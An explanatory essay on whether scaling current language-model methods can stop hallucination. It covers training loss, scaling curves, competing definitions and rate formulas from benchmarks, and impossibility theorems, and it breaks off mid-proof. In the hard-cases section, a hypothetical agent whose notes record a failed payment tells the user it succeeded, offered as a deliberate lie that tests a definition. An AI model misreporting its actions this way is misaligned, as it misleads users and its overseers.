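# Can large language models stop hallucinating and reason accurately about the world? The case that scaling current methods will not suffice, and the evidence

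## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these networks on very large collections of writing, then turn them into chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out tasks. The models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present a statement as true when it is false or when the source material they were given does not support it. Some researchers expect further training to reduce this fault. Others hold that it is inherent in the method, and that the method also fails to produce a dependable world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and how it changes, which a system can use to predict and plan. If they are right, making the networks bigger will not produce a system that reasons accurately about the world and indicates when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

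### How a language model is made

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.06 to "Sydney", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

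Pretraining sets the parameters. The network predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and an optimisation procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The procedure works to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confidently predicting the wrong token raises the loss sharply. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If most documents about Australia named Sydney as the capital, a network that favoured Sydney would have the lower loss.

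*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result of pretraining as an approximation to the distribution of language in context, which retains information from the training data in a lossy and biased compression. It is not a store of ready-made sentences. Engineers then freeze the parameters, and ordinary use does not change them.

A program writes a reply by picking one token from the distribution, adding it to the text and running the network again. It can always take the most probable token, or it can sample in proportion to the probabilities. With plain sampling, the network in the example would output Sydney about six times in a hundred, even though the right answer is the most probable. Because the probabilities add up to one, some token always comes out. Abstention, a reply such as "I don't know", happens only if those words are a likely continuation.

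All training after pretraining counts as post-training. In instruction tuning, engineers train the network further on curated pairs of requests and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare responses, and engineers use a reward computed from those preferences to train the network to produce the kind people liked. Lin points out that both procedures alter the same parameters that encode the network's knowledge. Post-training can therefore, at least in principle, change when a model abstains. Reinforcement learning can also use a reward from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers use rewards of this kind to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The current methods in dispute are pretraining followed by post-training, at growing scale.

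A finished product also includes software around the network. This software can search for documents and supply them to the network, which is called retrieval. It can also treat some of the network's output as commands to a calculator or a database and feed the results back in. Lin cites GeneGPT, a 2023 system that connected the model Codex to American biomedical databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although the network inside GeneGPT was still predicting tokens. Tools and retrieval have since become ordinary parts of commercial assistants.

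Scaling means increasing the inputs: parameters, training text, the computation that goes into training and, more recently, the computation that goes into each answer. Researchers have found that the pretraining loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as networks and datasets grow. A common form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other values to experiments. E remains however large the network gets, because no model could predict text perfectly. The curve describes how well models predict text on average, but it does not show at what point, if ever, a model will stop inventing facts.

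How much further scaling can go is uncertain. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might move from human-level to superhuman ability, developers could in principle increase effective computation and model size by a few more orders of magnitude over the coming years. The paper leaves open whether these increases will lead to leaps in quality.

### Two ways to fail

In 2023 a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief for a personal injury case. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* recounted in April 2024 that the brief cited more than six earlier cases that did not exist, a clear example of hallucination. Courts have since issued orders on disclosing and certifying AI use, though Lin notes that some of these orders cover AI use in general rather than targeting made-up sources.

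A model can also fail when the prompt contains everything it needs. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. But if the doors are made of glass and the contestant can see the car behind the door they picked, they should keep it. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, language models tended to give the standard answer to altered versions of the puzzle whether or not it made sense. Developers later corrected the models' responses to those prompts, but small changes of wording could bring the failure back. The textbook's account concerns earlier models and doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

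The lawyer needed facts that the network did not have. The glass-door puzzle requires no outside facts, but the system must follow the situation in the prompt rather than the familiar text that resembles it. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other. For example, a model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for reasoning.

### The argument and its critics

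The case against current methods runs as follows:

1. An answer is trustworthy only if the system has a correct internal model of the subject, or recognises that it lacks one.
2. Learning to predict text supplies neither of these reliably.
3. More data, parameters and computation, together with present kinds of post-training, do not close the gap.
4. So trustworthy answers require a different method.

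The best-known defender of this position is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs the company AMI Labs (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs and considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He also argues that small errors accumulate as a language model writes.

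Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued a related case for years and traces much of the unreliability to missing world models. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, collected mistakes such as a system labelling an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a paper sign reading "iPod" on it. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, still counts unreliability among the technology's main problems, but allows that reliability may be improving, if perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions of dollars invested. That claim concerns speed and money, and is much weaker than premise 3.

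Researchers on the other side hold that predicting text well enough requires modelling what the text describes. Some go much further. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argue that machines with general intelligence already exist, in a *Nature* comment described by Johnson (University of California, 2026).

Premise 1 is sensible as a way of ruling out lucky answers, but it leaves out checks made outside the model, which can also justify trust. A legal assistant that looked up every citation in a court database before showing it could be safe to rely on, even if its network could not distinguish real cases from invented ones.

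The basic support for premise 2 is that the loss rewards text for being likely, not for being true. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) gives the popular version, in which models predict the next word from patterns and guess when they lack the answer. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly told Scientific American that a model may be accurate where its training data are rich, but that its designers built it to answer even on topics the data do not cover.

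LeCun adds that language is the easy part. Speaking in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself in all conditions. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as tasks with predictable sequences, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. (The account comes from 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korean news story.) The comparison with the teenager is not entirely fair, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years watching things move. LeCun's supporters can answer that those years built a world model that reading alone would not have built.

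Opponents of premise 2 start their reply from the training process. A network trained on written records of chess games will often predict illegal moves if it learns only which moves tend to follow which. Tracking where the pieces stand would improve its predictions and lower its loss, so training pushes it towards doing that. This seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to track the board. A patchwork of shortcuts might predict typical games nearly as well and fail on unusual ones. We can't tell by reasoning alone which of the two a given network has learned.

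The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) offers two reasons to believe it. First, people learn from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Second, the brain may be better at forming compact abstractions, while a language model mostly stores special cases tied to their contexts. The first reason seems to me to be more about efficiency than about limits, because a network that needs trillions of words could still end up with an accurate model of the world. The second is more serious, because if it is correct, more data would mostly add more special cases.

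According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both sides of the dispute expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the improvements carry over to tasks that are really new.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 in a presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of those who responded, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also reports this result.

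The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). A little over half came from North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people, those who cared enough about AGI to answer.

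The survey item also covered all current approaches, not just language models, and a system could fall well short of general intelligence while hallucinating very little. Other answers in the survey are more relevant to this report. Around 60% disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Asked how to improve factuality, 73% rated research on new network architectures as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools, so many respondents must have rated both highly. These answers show that in early 2025 a mostly academic group doubted that scale could overcome premise 3. Their opinions predate the models of late 2025 and 2026 and cannot replace measurements of those models.

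### What "may not reach" could mean

People who say language models may never become reliable can mean different things, and they often use evidence for one claim to support another.

The most modest claim is that the hallucination rate can never be exactly zero. In January 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore presented a proof that every language model will sometimes hallucinate, because no such model can learn all computable functions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain much about particular errors. The proof is also compatible with a model that errs once in a billion replies, a rate few users would notice.

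A much stronger claim is that the rate cannot fall to a useful level. What counts as useful depends on the task. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, cites limited evidence that ChatGPT invented 0.6% of the academic references it gave when the questions concerned well-established science. A student who looks up every reference can tolerate that rate. A law firm that filed a thousand unchecked citations a year would submit about six fake ones at the same rate, and about one every ten years at 0.01%. Premise 3 depends on a claim this strong, and only measured rates on particular tasks can support it.

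Another possibility is that the rate can fall far enough, but only with the help of other components. Kambhampati's own view is close to this. He thinks language models generate ideas well but need "an architecture with verifiers", which are people or programs that check the output independently. In that case the argument's conclusion is true in a mild form, because engineers keep the language model and build checks around it. LeCun wants a more drastic change, to a system whose core learns to predict the world instead of text. Lin advises that any claim about capability should specify the whole deployed system, including its tools. A criticism that is correct for the network alone may not apply to the product people use.

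## What counts as a hallucination and how a rate is calculated

Two people can report very different hallucination rates for the same thousand model answers if they disagree about which answers count as hallucinations or divide by different totals. Researchers have not agreed on a standard for either. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of the term "hallucination."

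### From summaries to facts

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), the term "hallucination" began in machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Summarization researchers adopted it soon afterwards. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if that part was true.

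Maynez and colleagues had four systems write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and asked three annotators to mark anything the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce the same articles. For example, a journalist's sentence about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London said the election was in 2016, but the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues called true additions like this "factual hallucinations" and thought them acceptable when they improved a summary. However, over 90% of what the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

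The paper also defined two kinds of hallucination that researchers still use. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source. One system called Sadiq Khan the former mayor of London, although the article mentioned him only as a rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not in the source, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith.

Once people started asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, there was no source to check the answer against, and "hallucination" came to mean a fluent but false statement. Researchers now often distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the supplied text) from factuality (agreement with the world). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives a short history. An answer can have one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example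 of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is factual but unfaithful, and "Mars" is faithful but false.

Bang and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for output that disagrees with what the model had access to. They therefore redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, so the term now has two meanings in the literature. Their definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. The team used Wikipedia as a stand-in and also asked about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

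Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it must, because expressed doubt lets readers know that an answer may be wrong. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

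Kim and colleagues also propose a test that divides confident errors into two kinds. They ask the model the same question again in about ten different wordings, without adding hints. If any wording brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", since the model could produce the fact. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation", a clinical term for a false story that fills a gap in memory. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because better prompting may fix a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably needs outside information. But if the model answers the original question confidently and wrongly, then gets every rewording wrong and expresses doubt in one of them, the test classifies the whole case as expressed uncertainty, even though the person who asked the original question saw only a confident wrong answer.

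### Truth relative to a specified world

In December 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed a definition meant to cover all these uses. They start with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

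The disagreement disappears, they argue, once the tester specifies three things:

- **The reference world model** sets out what is true for the task. Here it could be the passage or the real world.
- **The view function** determines which part of that world the model can see. Here it sees the passage.
- **The conflict policy** says which source wins when sources disagree.

Together these fix a truth function T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown. If W is the reference world, P the conflict policy, x the input and C(y) the set of claims in an output y, then:

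y hallucinates if and only if T_{W,P}(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but not if the real world is the reference and takes priority.

The formula does not count a claim as a hallucination if its truth is "unknown". In another of the paper's examples, a model says that the fictional country Freedonia has two million people. Nothing establishes whether this is true, so the formula does not count it as a hallucination, but the annotators in the BBC study would have marked it as unsupported. To recover the older definition, a tester has to add a rule that anything missing from the document counts as false.

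The proposal treats a hallucination as an error in the model's internal picture of the world, or world model, that shows up in its output. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a benchmark of simulated rooms, chess positions and records of work in a Linux terminal. In the rooms and the chess games, software holds the true state of the world and can label answers without human judges. Some questions are about what is in view, and others are about what would happen next, for example after a fire or a flood. In the simulated rooms, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of the questions about what it could see and 25% of those about cause and effect. The benchmark counts a wrong prediction about a flood as a hallucination, although older usage would call it a reasoning error.

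I think hallucination is less closely tied to the quality of a system's world model than this suggests, and Liu and colleagues concede much of this. A system with an excellent internal model can still make overconfident statements when it sees only part of a situation. A web agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button can avoid hallucinating by saying that it doesn't know how to proceed, but it still fails the task. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence of a good world model, and researchers need to test the two separately.

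### Hard cases

A model with no information about a person's birthday guesses a date and happens to be right. The statement is true, so it is not a hallucination under the reference-world formula, and a benchmark would mark it correct. But guessing this way would produce a false answer for about 364 people in 365, and those errors will show up in a long enough test. If the model also supports its answer with an article that doesn't exist, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats the invented citation as a failure even when the claim is true.

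A model trained on data up to September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. Bang and colleagues call this a factual error but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, likewise classes it as outdated knowledge. The distinction helps engineers, who can often fix stale facts with retrieval, but the user receives a false statement either way. If the reference world is today's world, the answer is a hallucination unless it includes the cutoff date of the model's information.

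A question can contain a false premise. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know that Noah built it. A model's answer of "two" implies the same false claim, and the reference-world definition covers implied claims. Testers differ on how to score an answer that rejects the premise. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, passes such an answer even if it replaces the premise with another false claim. "It wasn't Moses, it was Abraham" would therefore pass, but it fails the formula because it contains a false claim.

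If a model says that 17 × 24 is 398, it has made a false claim about a world whose rules include arithmetic (the answer is 408). *HalluScore* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, includes calculation questions. Xu points out that no training set can list every addition, so a model has to generalise, and counts false generalisation as a form of hallucination. This is consistent, but it broadens the term to mean little more than "confident error". It is better to report separate rates for arithmetic errors and invented court cases, because a combined rate tells readers little about either.

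Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to press "Submit" on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent announces that it is clicking the Submit button. If it then reported that the payment had gone through, the state of the page would prove it wrong, and the report would be a hallucination under any definition that checks an agent's output against its environment. An agent that pressed "Cancel" and truthfully reported doing so would have made a different mistake, because it understood the page correctly but chose the wrong action.

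Suppose the agent's working notes record that the payment failed, but it tells the user that the payment succeeded. The formula counts this deliberate lie as a hallucination because the claim is false. Later in the same paper, however, Liu and colleagues restrict the word to incorrect beliefs, and put a model that is uncertain but has learned to sound sure in another category. This restriction conflicts with the formula because it depends on what is happening inside the system, while the formula needs only the output. Most benchmarks also check only outputs, so their rates would include any lies. Such rates suit a user who wants to know how often a model misleads people, but not a researcher who wants to infer that the model's beliefs are wrong.

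### What to divide by

A much-cited hallucination rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, using an automated question generator. The model gets no documents or tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. The rate is:

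hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the same formula for the current version. According to the company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that version has 3,000 questions, and accuracy and the hallucination rate are separate components of the company's overall index.

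Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, which is not how often a user meets a wrong answer. Take two imaginary models that each face 100 questions and give no partially correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | 43 | 14 |
| Abstentions | 7 | 56 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 20% |
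| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 43% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 32% |

A paralegal who has no time to check answers would prefer model B, which gives a third as many wrong answers as A. But almost a third of the answers B gives are wrong, which the 20% figure does not show. A quiz writer who looks everything up anyway would prefer A, because it gives 50 usable answers instead of 30. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes a similar distinction between made-up facts, which it says are never acceptable, and attempts at new code, which can be useful even if they might not work. B could also be the better model for a product with a search tool, since the software could run a search whenever B abstained.

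Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. Model A then scores 50 − 43k and model B scores 30 − 14k. They are equal when k is 20/29, or about 0.69, and B is better when k is higher. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that sets k at 1, which gives A 7 points and B 16. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

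The AA-Omniscience rate can also rise while a model becomes more useful. If a successor to model A gave 80 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 2 abstentions, its rate would be 90%, although its users would see fewer than half as many falsehoods as model A's users. Conversely, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has one of the three lowest rates on the current test (8%), presumably because it abstains often.

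The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly defined the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the model answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly (0.88 × 46%).

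### What other tests count

Other tests of short factual questions grade replies in similar ways but divide by different totals. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose questions each have a single indisputable answer, and sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers and report refusals separately. One of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) also excludes abstentions from the denominator. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempted questions and the share of questions a model declined. Models can rank differently on the two accuracy measures. OpenAI's o3 got slightly more questions right than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was right more often when it answered, because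 it declined more.

Tests of summaries and document-based answers measure faithfulness. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, for instance, is based on factual consistency. In the document part of FACTS, a model is given a text of up to 32,000 tokens and told to use nothing else, and an automated judge checks whether the text supports the reply. A good result is weak evidence of what the model can recall without a document. Tests that measure only support are also easy to game. Maynez and colleagues observed that a system could copy out the first sentence of every article and never contradict the source. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues guard against this by requiring an answer to include the essential facts as well as avoid contradictions.

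Checking a citation means confirming that the cited work exists and that it contains what the model attributes to it. *HalluHard* (2026) asks models for word-for-word quotations so that the checker can look for the passage in the source. If the checker cannot find the source, the benchmark counts a reference hallucination.

For long replies, the rate also depends on whether we count claims or whole replies. If a single reply makes nine true claims and one false one, the error rate is 10% by claims and 100% by replies. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* scored the same replies both ways. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of replies contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate therefore fell by a factor of nearly three by claims and more than four by replies.

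## Proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated

A measured hallucination rate describes one model on one test. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that a language model will hallucinate no matter how large it is or how good its training data are. Their theorems differ in their definition of hallucination, their assumptions about facts, and whether the model may decline to answer. How much each theorem matters for real systems depends on these differences.

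### A truth built to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves the broadest theorem. Nobody has a formal definition of correctness for ordinary language, so the paper uses a "formal world", a single function f that gives the only correct answer, f(s), to every possible question s. A language model is also a function from questions to answers, and the paper assumes only that it is computable, meaning that some program can work out each of its answers in a finite time. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an answer other than f(s) to at least one question s.

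The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take three models and three questions whose answers are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **5** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 6 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each true answer in the bottom row is one more than the diagonal number (in bold) in the same column. Model 1 answered 4 to question 1, so the true answer is 5. Model 2 answered 5 to question 2, so the true answer is 6. Each model is therefore wrong at least once. If we add a fourth model that gets all three questions right, the same rule makes it wrong on question 4. The full proof uses an infinite table, with a column for every possible question and a row for every training stage of every model on a list. The list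 can be infinite, and one such list includes every language model now in use.

A small change to the rule makes every model wrong infinitely many times. Each true answer must now differ from the answers of all the models down to that row. For question 3, the truth must differ from 2, 9 and 6, which the 7 in the table already does. Model 1 is now wrong from question 1 onwards, model 2 from question 2 onwards, and so on. Xu and colleagues apply this to a list with only one model and conclude that for every computable model there is a computable truth about which the model is wrong infinitely often.

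The proof starts with the model and then constructs a truth that the model gets wrong, so it does not show that the truth about medicine or case law is of this kind. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, and they list ordinary problems that some models cannot solve. One is listing every string of length n made from two letters. There are 2ⁿ of these, or about a quadrillion when n is 50, and no existing model could finish the list. Failing to finish is certainly a limitation, but few people would call it a hallucination.

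The definition is also very broad. It treats f(s) as the only correct output, so even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues relax this definition and concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that a model that answers some unfamiliar questions will hallucinate in some formal world. They also concede that the theorem does not apply when a model gets information about the truth from another source, such as a search engine or a database.

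The proof doesn't refer to neural networks or text prediction, so it would apply equally to a system built around a learned world model, and to people if the human brain is computable. Critics therefore can't use it as a reason to replace language models with something else.

The diagonal argument also doesn't show how often the errors occur. Suppose that users ask question n with probability 1/2ⁿ. A model that is wrong only on questions from number 21 onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but those questions together come up about once in a million times. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it, by constructing a single truth about which all computable models are wrong infinitely often. But they also prove that some training method can make the probability of a hallucination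 as small as anyone likes, provided that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, all the training answers are acceptable, and there are enough of them.

Their proof uses a program that simply memorises its data, storing every question and answer in a table and returning a blank for anything else. With enough data, the table will contain almost every question that a user asks. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the strings, and 26 letters and a space can form about 10⁵⁷ different strings of 40 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better in the worst case without assuming something about the structure of language. They use the memoriser only for the proof and don't recommend building it.

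This result rebuts a common use of the diagonal argument. If a chatbot often gives false answers, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm, not in the mere existence of an infinite set of questions it gets wrong. The result is a much weaker reason for optimism, because it does not show that any feasible amount of training would bring the rate of false answers close to zero.

### Facts that occur only once

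Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a theorem that does give a rate. They made the conditions as favourable to the model as they could. The training documents contain no errors, each document states at most one fact, the world never changes, and nobody writes prompts that invite mistakes. They considered only arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Their example is who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and a person's birthday is another.

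Treat the training documents as random draws from some much larger source. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will state a fact that the training data do not contain. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the singleton rate:

singleton rate = (number of facts that occur exactly once) / (number of training documents)

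To see why this works, we can remove one document at random and treat it as the next draw. The remaining documents lack its fact only if that fact occurred once in the whole collection, and the chance of this is exactly the singleton rate.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Four million well-known people account for 80 million of them, at 20 statements each. The other 20 million statements concern 20 million people who each appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%, because the theorem defines it as a share of statements rather than a share of people, which would be 83%. If someone collected more text from the same source, about one in five of the new birthday statements would concern a person not already in the data.

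Pretraining pushes a model to match the source of its training data. A model that matched this source would also make about 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements about people whose birthdays are not in that data. It would have no information about those dates, so each would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and on average fewer than one of the 200 would be correct.

Kalai and Vempala call a model that matches its source in this way calibrated. The word usually describes forecasts: a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Here it means that when a model produces certain statements with some probability, those statements have on average the same probability in the source. Their bound holds with at least 99% probability:

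hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for large collections. The third term is tiny only when falsehoods far outnumber facts, as they do for sandwiches, because there are so many combinations of person, food, place and day. For birthdays, if the only possible falsehoods are the 364 wrong dates for each person, the term is 300/364, or about 0.82. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 0.2 leaves a negative number, so this version of the theorem gives no guarantee for the birthday example at that level of confidence. A version published in 2025 does give one, as described below.

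The proof also assumes regularity, meaning that, given the training data, all statements missing from them are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic. The training data may never mention that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model can learn the rule that makes it true. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow rules.

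Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that occur many times in the training data. Books and articles usually appear in many places, including catalogues, CVs and other people's bibliographies. Their singleton rate should be low, so the theorem can't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. The same is probably true of court cases, since later judgments cite earlier ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they have limited capacity and must store many other kinds of information. In that case, larger models or retrieval could help.

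A larger training set may not help much with facts that occur only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. A bigger web crawl covers some people who were missing before, but it also brings in new people who appear only once.

No general theorem could establish a much higher minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorises the training facts and gives the unseen statements a total probability equal to the singleton rate. With high probability the algorithm is close to calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

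*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests the relationship in simulations, where the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The simulations used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, so the results are better evidence for the theory's logic than for how a modern assistant behaves.

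Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem applies to models that are still calibrated in this special sense, and post-training can change that calibration.

### Generating is harder than checking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It compares generating a response with judging whether a supplied response is valid, and proves that a model that often misjudges validity must also make errors when it generates responses.

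To set up the second task, which they call Is-It-Valid, take half the examples from error-free training data. Make the other half by pairing prompts with random wrong responses. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it gives every response a probability. The rule is to accept a response if its probability is above a threshold and to reject it otherwise. The theorem is:

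err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − (max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c|) − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model generates an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that it classifies wrongly.
- **|V_c|** is the number of valid responses to a prompt c, and **|E_c|** is the number of plausible wrong ones. The formula uses the largest |V_c| and the smallest |E_c| over all prompts.
- **δ** is the difference between how often the model generates responses above the threshold and how often the training distribution contains them. The threshold is 1 / min_c |E_c|.

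The proof covers two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a wrong response, it must give that response a probability above the threshold, which is at least twice the response's weight in the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generated errors as it does to its error rate on the test. If the model rejects valid responses, the training distribution puts some of its probability on responses below the threshold, and a model with a small δ must put about as much there. But each prompt has only a few valid responses, and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability, so most of the probability the model puts there must fall on errors.

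For the birthday example, take a person who does not appear in the training data. The model can't tell the right date from a wrong one, so its classifications are no better than coin flips. If one question in five concerns such people, these failures alone make it wrong on about 10% of the test. Doubling this gives 20%, which is the singleton rate again. Kalai and colleagues state this case as a separate theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples:

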